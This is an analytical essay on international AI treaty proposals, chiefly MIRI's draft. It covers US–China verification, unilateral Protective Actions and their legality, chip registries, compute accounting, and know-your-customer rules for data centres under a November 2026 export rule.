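An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Every proactive decision would require both to agree, and either could veto a decision of the permanent staff, called the Coalition Technical Body. The staff would monitor data centres and could order a pause in a training run that showed worrying capabilities. In an emergency, its Director-General could also tighten the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments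 approved it. Other countries could join the agreement and speak at the Council's invitation, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members.

Most everyday enforcement would be domestic. Each party would have to ban oversized training runs within its jurisdiction and give an agency the power to punish restricted research. The agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and set up a secure way for them to report accidental discoveries. The United States would need new legislation for this, since BIS has no authority over domestic training runs.

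A party that suspected another of cheating would notify that party, the Director-General and the Council. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI. An accuser not satisfied with the explanation could take the matter to the Council, which could order extra monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

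This process could work against a smaller country, but it is weak against the United States and China because either can block a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI draft, such an inspection needs the consensus of the Council, so if the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, China would have to vote for the inspection. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. A finding of violation presumably needs consensus too. The OPCW, by contrast, lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects.

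The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments other sources of information. The technical body must share everything it learns with the United States and China, and each may also verify compliance itself using satellites and other intelligence. Parties promise not to interfere with this monitoring or conceal anything from it. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States could not enter the building, but it would learn that China did not want it inspected.

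The veto would also protect companies abroad. In the running case, suppose the country hosting the data centre had joined the agreement. If the Chinese developer planned a training run large enough to need approval, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to consent in writing, so the United States could stop the run before it started. But if the operator secretly kept a second building full of chips, China could veto an international inspection of it, even though the building was in neither China nor the United States. The host government could still send in its own police.

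MIRI's earlier draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had a different structure. Its *Article III* makes an International Superintelligence Agency the enforcer, with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat. A conference of all the parties, each with one vote, elects the other ten members and sets policy. The council can order a challenge inspection by simple majority, and no member has a veto.

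The later draft no longer allows the United States or China to be outvoted, probably to make them more willing to join. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two governments have most of the power over AI anyway, and that the agreement can be changed quickly if few governments have to approve changes.

A two-member body can also stop working over an unrelated quarrel. The United States and Russia oversaw New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, through a commission that decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that the commission did not meet after October 2021 and that Russia stopped inspections in August 2022. Russia suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments promised to respect the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check the other. A dispute over Taiwan could have the same effect on an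 AI agreement. Taiwan also makes most advanced AI chips, but it could not easily join a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States.

### Protective Actions

If the Council cannot or will not act, Article XII of the draft lets a party take Protective Actions alone when it has "credible evidence" that somebody is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits. These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The target can be a party or a country that never joined. Except in emergencies, the party taking action should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

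Several conditions are meant to prevent abuse. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to seize territory or change a regime. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publicly name its targets and state what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can respond if it finds the attacker broke the rules.

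The trigger is broad because, under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the existing Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much to train. A government could therefore treat a new, unauthorised training run half the size of DeepSeek-R1's as an attempt to build superintelligence, without evidence of the developer's aim.

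The review offers little protection against the two Council members. If the Council decides by consensus, the United States could block a finding that an American strike had been disproportionate, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* web draft has almost identical rules on force, but it also requires the Council to report to the conference of all parties, where a majority could presumably condemn a great power.

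A country would remain subject to Protective Actions after withdrawing. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions, and they mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

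Between the United States and China, the agreement would rest on mutual surveillance and the threat of unilateral action. For other states, it would be closer to supervision by those two powers. Neither arrangement is much like the IAEA, although the draft uses many of the IAEA's terms.

### Agencies, chip suppliers and saboteurs

An agency with its own right of inspection would depend less on American and Chinese goodwill, but governments would have to create it first. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP immediately and negotiate about an agency later. Until then, each government would regulate its own developers, declare its large concentrations of chips and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. This treaty would be easier to sign than one that immediately opened data centres to foreign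 inspectors. But given the Council's failures over Syria and Iran, a complaint about a permanent member or its ally would probably lead only to debate. States might also never create the agency, because a promise to negotiate "in good faith" does not oblige them to reach agreement.

Governments could instead enforce a limit by controlling the supply of chips. The MIRI draft includes such an arrangement, which the supplying countries could adopt separately. Parties to the agreement may buy AI chips under supervision, while other countries get none. The arrangement is partly modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict sales of nuclear technology.

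Withholding chips has two advantages over punishment. It happens before a violation, and it gives outsiders a reason to join. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the pause-button proposal, compares it to an employer withholding tax before paying wages. Only a few governments would have to cooperate, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the memory those chips need.

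But the suppliers have to stay united, and China already makes some AI chips of its own. A supply agreement also cannot restrict chips already sold, unless their owners need replacements or spare parts. The MIRI version would not stop a developer in a non-member country from renting chips inside a member country, as the Chinese developer does in the running case. Scher and colleagues rely on monitoring to keep such a developer within the training limits, and add that the parties could ban these rentals if necessary.

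Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A government that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, perhaps starting with covert interference in its training runs and, if all else failed, attacking its data centres. This expectation would deter it without a treaty or any agreement on who had broken a rule.

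This may be a fair description of how great powers would behave anyway. But it would prevent a dangerous project only if the rival could discover the project in time and damage it, and if the owner believed the threat and knew what would provoke the rival. A treaty with a compute limit would make it easier for the owner to know this, because both sides could refer to the same number.

Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, yet by 2025 Iran had its 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Sabotage might delay an AI developer less, because the developer could keep copies of its partly trained model elsewhere and resume training on other chips. If the developer rented those chips, its opponent would also have to attack a data centre in a third country,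 perhaps one that other tenants were also using. A developer that expected sabotage would also have a good reason to hide its project, which would make it harder for everyone to verify.

### Whether force against outsiders would be lawful

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. A country outside the MIRI agreement would therefore not violate it by training a model of any size. The parties could generally still refuse to sell that country chips, because states have wide freedom to choose what they export, but attacking its data centres would need a separate legal justification.

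Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another. This covers airstrikes, and many governments think it also covers cyberattacks that do comparable damage. Slowing a training run by corrupting files may not count as force, though it could still violate the target's sovereignty. The ban on threats also limits deterrence, since a government may not threaten an attack it would have no right to carry out.

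The UN Charter's ban on the use of force has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack that is clearly about to happen. The traditional test requires a danger so immediate that it leaves no choice of means and no time to deliberate. It dates back to the dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837. Far fewer governments and lawyers accept force against a danger that may develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

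The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". But training a model is not an armed attack, even if it might lead to catastrophe, and the developer's government may intend no harm. The draft also departs from existing law by permitting force when forbidden AI work is imminent, whereas the *Caroline* test requires an imminent attack.

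A defender of the draft could answer that the imminence requirement is meant to make states wait until force is their only remaining option. If a superintelligence could kill everyone soon after its creation, the last chance to act would come before the developer finished training it. Some governments already argue that states should consider whether they are facing their last chance to prevent an attack when judging whether it is imminent. I would not dismiss this argument if there were strong evidence that a particular project was about to produce such a system.

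Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a cautious limit in a treaty, but it makes an attack on a project hard to justify as self-defence, because the attacker would have to show that this particular project posed an immediate danger.

The legal position is somewhat better between parties to the draft, because a government can consent to foreign military action on its territory, and the parties agree in advance that a proper Protective Action is not aggression. Lawyers would dispute whether consent given years earlier covers a strike that the government opposes when it happens. Under Article 103 of the Charter, Charter obligations also prevail over those in other treaties. A country that had left the agreement could also say it had withdrawn its consent.

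The Security Council is a sounder route because it can declare a threat to international peace and issue orders that bind every UN member. It did this in 2004, when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. If the United States and China had already agreed on an AI limit, they would still have to persuade the other three veto holders, Russia, Britain and France, and enough of the elected members.

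Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. They would rather write the rules down, which they think would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. They cite Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. These examples show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. Scher and colleagues also cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Security Council imposed those, and a coalition does not have the Council's authority over other countries.

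### Whether great powers would accept such a body

In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, and insisted that no government should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the other members to outvote it. Under MIRI's web draft, the United States and China would have to accept a similar risk. The later draft removes that risk, but both governments would still have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres and give up their largest training runs.

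Scher and colleagues concede that under the agreement the United States would lose its lead in AI, give up useful capabilities and risk leaks of sensitive information. Trump, who opposes "globalist regulation" of AI, would be unlikely to accept those terms. China and the United States might each suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down. Russia, Britain and France have vetoes in the Security Council but would start without a vote in the new council.

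The drafters reply that leaders who took even a 10% chance of human extinction seriously would accept these burdens, and that other countries would join to get chips and security. This is plausible, but it requires leaders in Washington and Beijing to change their minds at about the same time. If only one government became alarmed, the other could see its proposals as a chance to pull ahead.

Scher and colleagues therefore also describe a gradual path that begins with joint declarations and early monitoring, then adds secure communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and annual confidential disclosures about advanced AI systems and data centres. Limits on training come only after these steps. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, but neither government has announced that it will tell the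 other where its data centres are or when it plans a large training run.

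## How entitlements are defined and recorded

Before the United States and China could check each other's data centres, they would have to agree on what each side is allowed to have. "Access to AI" is a loose term for several different permissions: to own chips, to use a certain amount of compute, to run a particular training job or to receive the finished model.

### Four kinds of entitlement

| Entitlement | Who grants it | Can the holder transfer it? | When it lapses |
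|---|---|---|---|
| To hold chips | In law, BIS for licensed exports. In the MIRI draft, the agreement itself, within limits | A BIS licence only with BIS's written approval | A BIS licence normally lasts four years, but the buyer keeps the chips |
| To use an amount of compute | Today, a cloud provider by contract. In some proposals, a regulator | Customers can often resell it unless the contract forbids this | Rented hours lapse if nobody uses them; a total allowance lasts until spent |
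| To run a training job | No US, EU or Chinese law requires permission. In the MIRI draft, the coalition's authorities | It makes little sense to, because the approval covers one planned run | When the run ends or the plan changes |
| To receive a model or service | Usually the developer, by contract | Online access, if the contract allows it; anyone with a copy of the weights can pass it on | When the provider cuts off access; a copy of the weights keeps working |

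The MIRI draft allows people to hold up to 16 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, without supervision. Scher and colleagues price that many chips at about $500,000 in 2025. Larger collections must be in monitored facilities. Even within the 16-chip limit, any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval, and the ban begins at 10²⁴. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in about nine days and reach 10²⁴ in two and a half years.

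A compute allowance can limit total computation, computing speed or both. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Two of them, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and also cap speed, at 10¹⁹ operations per second in Miotti's proposal and 10²⁰ in Aguirre's. A cluster running constantly at Aguirre's speed cap would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, while one at Miotti's would need more than three years. Few developers would wait that long, so under Miotti's proposal the speed cap would usually limit training before the cap on the total did.

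Approval for a training run has to specify what the developer may do to the model afterwards. Otherwise a developer could get permission for a modest run and then keep improving the model. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a new licence for any change that makes a model more capable. Their rule addresses concerns about capabilities more directly, but someone has to judge whether a given change increased them.

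The right to receive a model's weights is the hardest entitlement to revoke, because a developer loses control of the weights once it hands them over. If the developer instead serves the model over the internet, it can end access by closing the account. A treaty that promised members "access to models" would need to specify whether they would receive the weights or use the models over the internet.

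### Why treaties grant entitlements

A treaty that only imposed restrictions would attract few countries beyond those already afraid of the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, therefore also offers benefits. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members also undertake to exchange equipment, materials and information for those purposes.

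Article IV does not specify whether this right includes enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. Iran has long insisted that it does, and the United States has rejected this. Entitlements to AI chips would cause similar arguments, because a hospital's chips could run an existing model one month and help train a new one the next.

Promising countries finished models would be safer than promising them the means to build their own, much as selling a country reactor fuel is safer than selling it an enrichment plant. But a foreign supplier can cut off a country that depends on it. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan partly to guard against this. A promise of AI services would need a similar guarantee, perhaps data centres that no single government could switch off, though it is not obvious who would host them.

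*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would promise not to use their most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs, and countries that stayed out would have restricted access to such chips.

The web draft on the If Anyone Builds It site has a similar rule. According to its notes, chip sales to members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chip-making equipment would not, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. A departing member's chips would be out of date within a few years, but its factories could keep making new ones. The notes also list safety from attack as a benefit of joining, since members could make and own chips "without a protective response from other states".

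The more outsiders can get without joining, the weaker this incentive is. If they can rent chips in member countries, a government that mainly wants computing power for its companies gains little from joining. Banning these rentals would make membership more attractive, and the notes suggest that members could even stop outsiders from using their models over the internet. The members' own companies would lose customers under either ban.

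Suppliers may also make exceptions. India never joined the NPT, and it tested nuclear explosives in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule that buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status must accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. The United States pushed for the exemption, largely because it wanted India as a partner. Governments that sell chips would be similarly tempted to exempt any large country that refused to sign.

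### Following a chip through the registry

A members-only market needs a record of who has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that seven include a registry of chip locations. They do not list a registry for the eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but that proposal includes a chain-of-custody database that would store much the same information. None of these registries exists yet.

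A registry should start recording a chip before it is finished. A silicon wafer yields many chips, and some of them fail testing. If the factory registered only those that passed, a dishonest manufacturer could report good chips as failures and sell them unregistered. The If Anyone Builds It notes therefore recommend monitoring the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory as well as packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors can use the memory to check the number of chips. If each chip needs six stacks and the manufacturer has used 720,000, it should be able to show inspectors about 120,000 chips, including the failures.

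The manufacturer then creates the entry. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have the entry include the chip's serial number, past and present owners, declared end use, location and every transfer between organisations or across borders. I would add the chip's model and computing power, and the licence under which the manufacturer sold it.

The registry also needs a definition of a chip. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and its NVL72 server contains 72 B200s. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, industry reports of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. Epoch, which estimates how much AI hardware exists, has to cross-check such reports. If a seller registered superchips and the buyer registered processors, the buyer would appear to have twice as many chips as the seller sold.

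When the manufacturer sells the chip to a server maker, both should report the sale. The seller remains responsible until the buyer confirms that the chip has arrived, so someone is always accountable for a chip in transit. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of transfers, which would give officials time to check that the buyer is entitled to the chip. The server maker then sells the server to the data centre's operator, which records the building and the date of installation. If the operator later moves the server to another building, it has to update the registry even though the chip's owner has not changed. Confirming that the chip is in that building requires separate checks on the hardware.

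An operator could exploit repairs by reporting a working chip as broken, receiving a replacement and keeping both. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip counts as working until someone certifies its destruction. The operator therefore has to return it or account for it, and the replacement gets its own entry. Somebody other than the owner should certify the destruction, because the owner might sell the chip and report it destroyed.

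A data-centre registry would record each site's operator, power supply, number of chips and main tenants. It would need to define a site, because otherwise an operator could stay below a threshold by dividing its chips between neighbouring buildings. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart. This definition works for research, but if a law used it, an operator could avoid the threshold by building half of its data centre 11 km away.

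Epoch AI's public database is the nearest thing to a prototype registry. Its fifth-largest site by power capacity is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, at 473 MW, but the columns for the owner and user of the site's chips are blank. The reason may be innocent, since companies often keep such arrangements secret. Researchers could measure a very large data centre from satellite images without being able to name its tenants, but a registry could require the operator to name them.

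### Finding a missing batch

To check nuclear material, IAEA inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there. At a plant that processes powders and liquids, the figures never match exactly, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Chips are easier to account for because each is a separate object with a serial number, so a perfect ledger would match the physical count exactly.

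Here is an invented ledger for one quarter and one type of chip:

| Holder | Opening stock | Made or received | Sent on | Destroyed | Closing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 2,000 | 120,000 | 119,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Server makers | 5,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Data centres | 400,000 | 115,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 514,000 |
| All holders | 407,000 | 120,000 made | – | 1,600 | 523,000 |

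The server makers sent out 118,000 chips, but the data centres received only 115,600, which leaves 2,400 missing. An auditor who visited the holders one at a time would not find this gap, because each holder's books balance. The totals show the same gap, since 407,000 plus 120,000 minus 1,600 is 525,400 and the holders declare only 523,000. The missing chips would fill 300 eight-chip servers. Their serial numbers would show which server maker sold them and to whom.

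The batch is only 2% of the quarter's shipments, but its 2,400 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would exceed the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about six days.

The 2,400 missing chips may have an innocent explanation. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that manufacturers often record a sale when they deliver to a server maker, and that chips can take weeks or months after delivery to start running in a data centre. A registry would therefore need an entry for chips in transit, with a deadline for the buyer to confirm their arrival. If the missing chips turned up in the next quarter, the inspectors could close the case.

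The ledger would not expose chips that the manufacturer never declared, or a false delivery record that a server maker and a data centre had agreed on. The count of memory stacks might reveal the undeclared chips, but detecting the false delivery would require someone to count the chips on site.

A verifier can keep a similar ledger of computing time, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls "compute accounting". A data centre's operator records what the chips did, and the verifier checks as much of the record as possible. The operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

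Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the verifier confirms what happened in 6.9 million of them, leaving 300,000 unverified. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 350,000 chip-hours if the chips reach 40% of peak speed, but only about 280,000 if they reach 50%, so the unverified hours could be enough for one. Two data centres could also each contribute part of their unverified time to the same run. An agreement would have to settle which percentage of peak speed to assume, and the verifier would need to add up the unverified hours across all the sites that could work together.

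### What a registry that starts now would miss

Most proposals work best for new chips, but companies already own millions of chips. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others. Epoch had identified which facilities house the chips for only about 15% of the total.

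The 20.2 million figure probably counts H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* gives the same number in that unit, as of 31 March 2026. By Epoch's conversion, one of Google's seventh-generation AI chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, and a chip weaker than an H100 counts as less than one. The difference matters little for estimating computing power. But a registry lists individual chips by serial number, so subtracting its entries from 20.2 million would not show how many chips were missing.

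Epoch's analysis placed 26% of the 20.2 million in data centres that it had identified, and it has since found many more. By 16 September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put the identified share of global AI compute at 44%, across 86 sites. The latest estimate, for 3 December, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody outside the companies knows the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page estimates it from revenue, company statements and analysts' reports, and most of its ranges span a factor of about two. A registry with declared production figures would remove much of this uncertainty.

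Chips without a named owner are not necessarily hidden. Epoch's "Other" category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and firms that buy hardware for themselves. CoreWeave, one of the cloud companies, has 850 MW of data-centre capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unexplained. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. One owner seems unlikely to have all the unexplained chips.

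A chip's traced owner may also not be its beneficiary. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company, not the tenant. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic 1.19 million, although both own very little of their hardware. A registry that recorded only owners would therefore almost entirely miss two of the largest users. Finding out who is behind a tenant takes further ownership checks.

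Registering most of the existing stock might be easier than these gaps suggest. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American, so a US law requiring them to declare their chips could put most of the stock on record. The MIRI draft sets a 120-day deadline for an inventory, which seems feasible for these companies.

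The rest would be harder to account for. Smugglers would not register their chips, and Epoch keeps its estimate of chips smuggled into China separate from its main figures. Its sales data covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so any comparison based on it would miss chips from smaller designers. Many data centres under 100 MW attract little publicity. Honest owners could also appear to be hiding chips if they scrapped hardware before the registry opened and have no certificate to prove it.

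A registry could cover only new chips while the old ones wear out, but this might leave too much compute unregistered. Epoch points out that sales have grown so fast that chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of the world's AI compute. If that growth continued, a registry opened today would cover most compute by the end of 2028. But an agreement strict enough to need a registry might also slow chip production, and unregistered chips would then remain a large share for longer. With a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, even a small unregistered share would be too much.

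### Who may read the registry

A complete registry would be useful to the companies and governments it is meant to restrain. Rival companies could see who was preparing for a large training run, and chip sellers could see which customers were short of hardware. A government could use the addresses in it to choose targets for sabotage or airstrikes.

Some information about companies' computing capacity is already public. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and anyone can buy satellite photographs of a data centre. Outsiders know much less about how a company's chips are divided among users. Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind in December 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents because outsiders do not know how much of Google's hardware goes to DeepMind and how much to search, advertising or cloud customers.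 A registry that recorded users as well as owners would show this division.

Different readers could see different levels of detail. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed data about their missiles and bombers twice a year, with an identifier for each one, while the public saw only totals. An AI agreement could similarly publish national totals and reserve addresses and serial numbers for inspectors. Smaller countries might still object to the MIRI draft because Malaysia, for example, would have to show the US and Chinese governments where its chips were, but the draft gives it no right to see the same information about theirs.

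A government that did not trust the inspectors with the whole registry could first give them a hash of each entry, then reveal only the entries for buildings the inspectors chose to visit. It would need to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival that knew the format could hash likely combinations of serial numbers and addresses until it found a match.

Customs officers and buyers of used chips need much less information. They could submit a serial number and learn whether the seller was entitled to transfer that chip, without finding out who else owned chips or where those chips were.

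## How the real beneficiary is identified

A chip registry can show who owns a chip, but the owner is often not the user. A server maker buys chips to build into machines, a leasing company may buy the machines and lease them to a data centre, and the data centre rents computing time to customers, some of whom rent it to others. These ordinary arrangements can put three or four contracts between the buyer on the chip maker's invoice and the company that trains a model. A company barred from buying chips can use the same arrangements to hide that it is using them.

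Governments already make banks find out who their customers are, to prevent money laundering. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed the same duty for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would check any customer who rented more than a set amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government, which would adjust the threshold over time. Egan and Heim argued that rented compute is easier to control than chips, because a provider can limit or cut off a customer's access at any time, while a seller cannot recall a chip. They also wanted to close the gap that apparently let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy.

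The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 addresses the same gap further up the supply chain, by making companies that sell chips to a foreign data centre responsible for knowing whom the data centre serves.

### What a check involves

The data centre operator in the running case would first check its customer's identity. It would collect registration documents, an address and the names of the people who may sign contracts, and compare them with government lists. One of these is BIS's Unverified List of foreign companies that officials have been unable to check. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a company may be listed because, for example, nobody can locate it or it cannot show what happened to its goods. An identity check will catch a company that doesn't exist, but not a shell company with genuine papers.

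The operator must then find out who owns and controls the customer. American banks must identify every individual who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, directly or through other companies, and one individual who runs it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). If five people own 20% each, the bank only has to identify the manager. BIS seems to expect more of data centres, whose checks must cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by anyone in a restricted country, apparently with no minimum percentage. Someone can also have control without owning shares, such as a lender with the right to appoint directors.

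Next the operator asks what the compute is for. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, advises data centres to get written statements about this, including whether the customer will train models. A dishonest customer may lie, so the operator should compare the answer with what it knows about the business and question, for example, a design studio with 20 employees that wants 800 H100s. BIS's general guidance for exporters, in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, lists red flags such as an order that does not fit the buyer's needs, or a buyer who declines installation and testing that the price includes.

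The customer should also estimate how many chips it will use, at which sites and for how long, so the operator can compare actual use with the estimate. A chatbot for European users would probably be busiest during the European day. If all the chips instead ran at full load for two months, the operator would have reason to suspect training. It can see this from billing and power data without reading the customer's files. The operator also has to repeat the ownership check, because a Chinese company could buy the customer during the contract. Katten recommends contracts that forbid resale to restricted countries and let the operator audit, suspend or terminate the customer.

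Finally, the operator keeps records of what it asked, what it received and when. Without these records, an investigator could not tell whether a customer had deceived the operator or the operator had never checked. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years.

Much of this was already expected before November. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (February 2026) describes due diligence as something data centres were expected to do in exchange for access to controlled technology. The new rule sets a threshold above which a licence is required and penalises suppliers for not asking.

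### The trigger in the November 2026 rule

Morrison Foerster confirms that the rule took effect on publication, on 19 November. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that it starts after 90 days, but that period applies only to data centres that were already serving restricted customers.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies from restricted countries. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the chips added together. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo. Katten lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS considers each application on its merits, so it may grant a licence.

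An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing the trigger of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses it with its 758th H100. National Law Review (2026) does the same calculation for Nvidia's newer chips and gets 334 for the B200 and 223 for the B300. All three counts are small compared with the 100,000-chip clusters the industry builds.

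But TPP measures speed, not total computation, so a Chinese developer can rent 757 H100s indefinitely without triggering the rule. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, these chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 days and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over six months.

An operator cannot avoid the trigger just by dividing the chips between buildings, because the count includes "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as one unit, even if they are connected only digitally. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest, which might keep some sites out of the count.

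It is less clear whether operators should add together the compute rented by different customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 H100s each, neither reaches the trigger, but together they exceed it. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access received by companies within the rule's scope, which suggests a combined total. Katten advises operators to track the compute of each customer group, so a cautious operator would track both the combined total and each group's total.

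### Parents, intermediaries and silence

A company counts as restricted if it, or the *ultimate parent* at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in a restricted country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose. A Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker may also count if it has its headquarters there.

The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond ownership to customers from any country that train or supply models for restricted companies. Read literally, this could include a French company that trains its own model on rented chips and licenses it to a bank in Beijing. An operator could identify all of the French company's shareholders and still not know about the bank.

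"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can count as knowing that it is supplying a restricted customer without being certain of it. To show that it lacked knowledge, the seller is expected to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information or is "unable to provide" it, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the red flag before shipping.

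Without the presumption, a seller that asked no questions might find it easier to deny knowledge than one that asked and got a worrying answer. The presumption removes much of that advantage. But the rule treats inability to disclose the same as refusal, so a data centre that cannot disclose its customers because of local privacy law could lose its supply of chips, just like one that is hiding a customer.

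To use the rule's exception for recommender systems, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it receives and what checks the supplier made. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. Katten notes that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exception by saying that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days. The exception depends on the customer being honest about what the chips are for, because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model.

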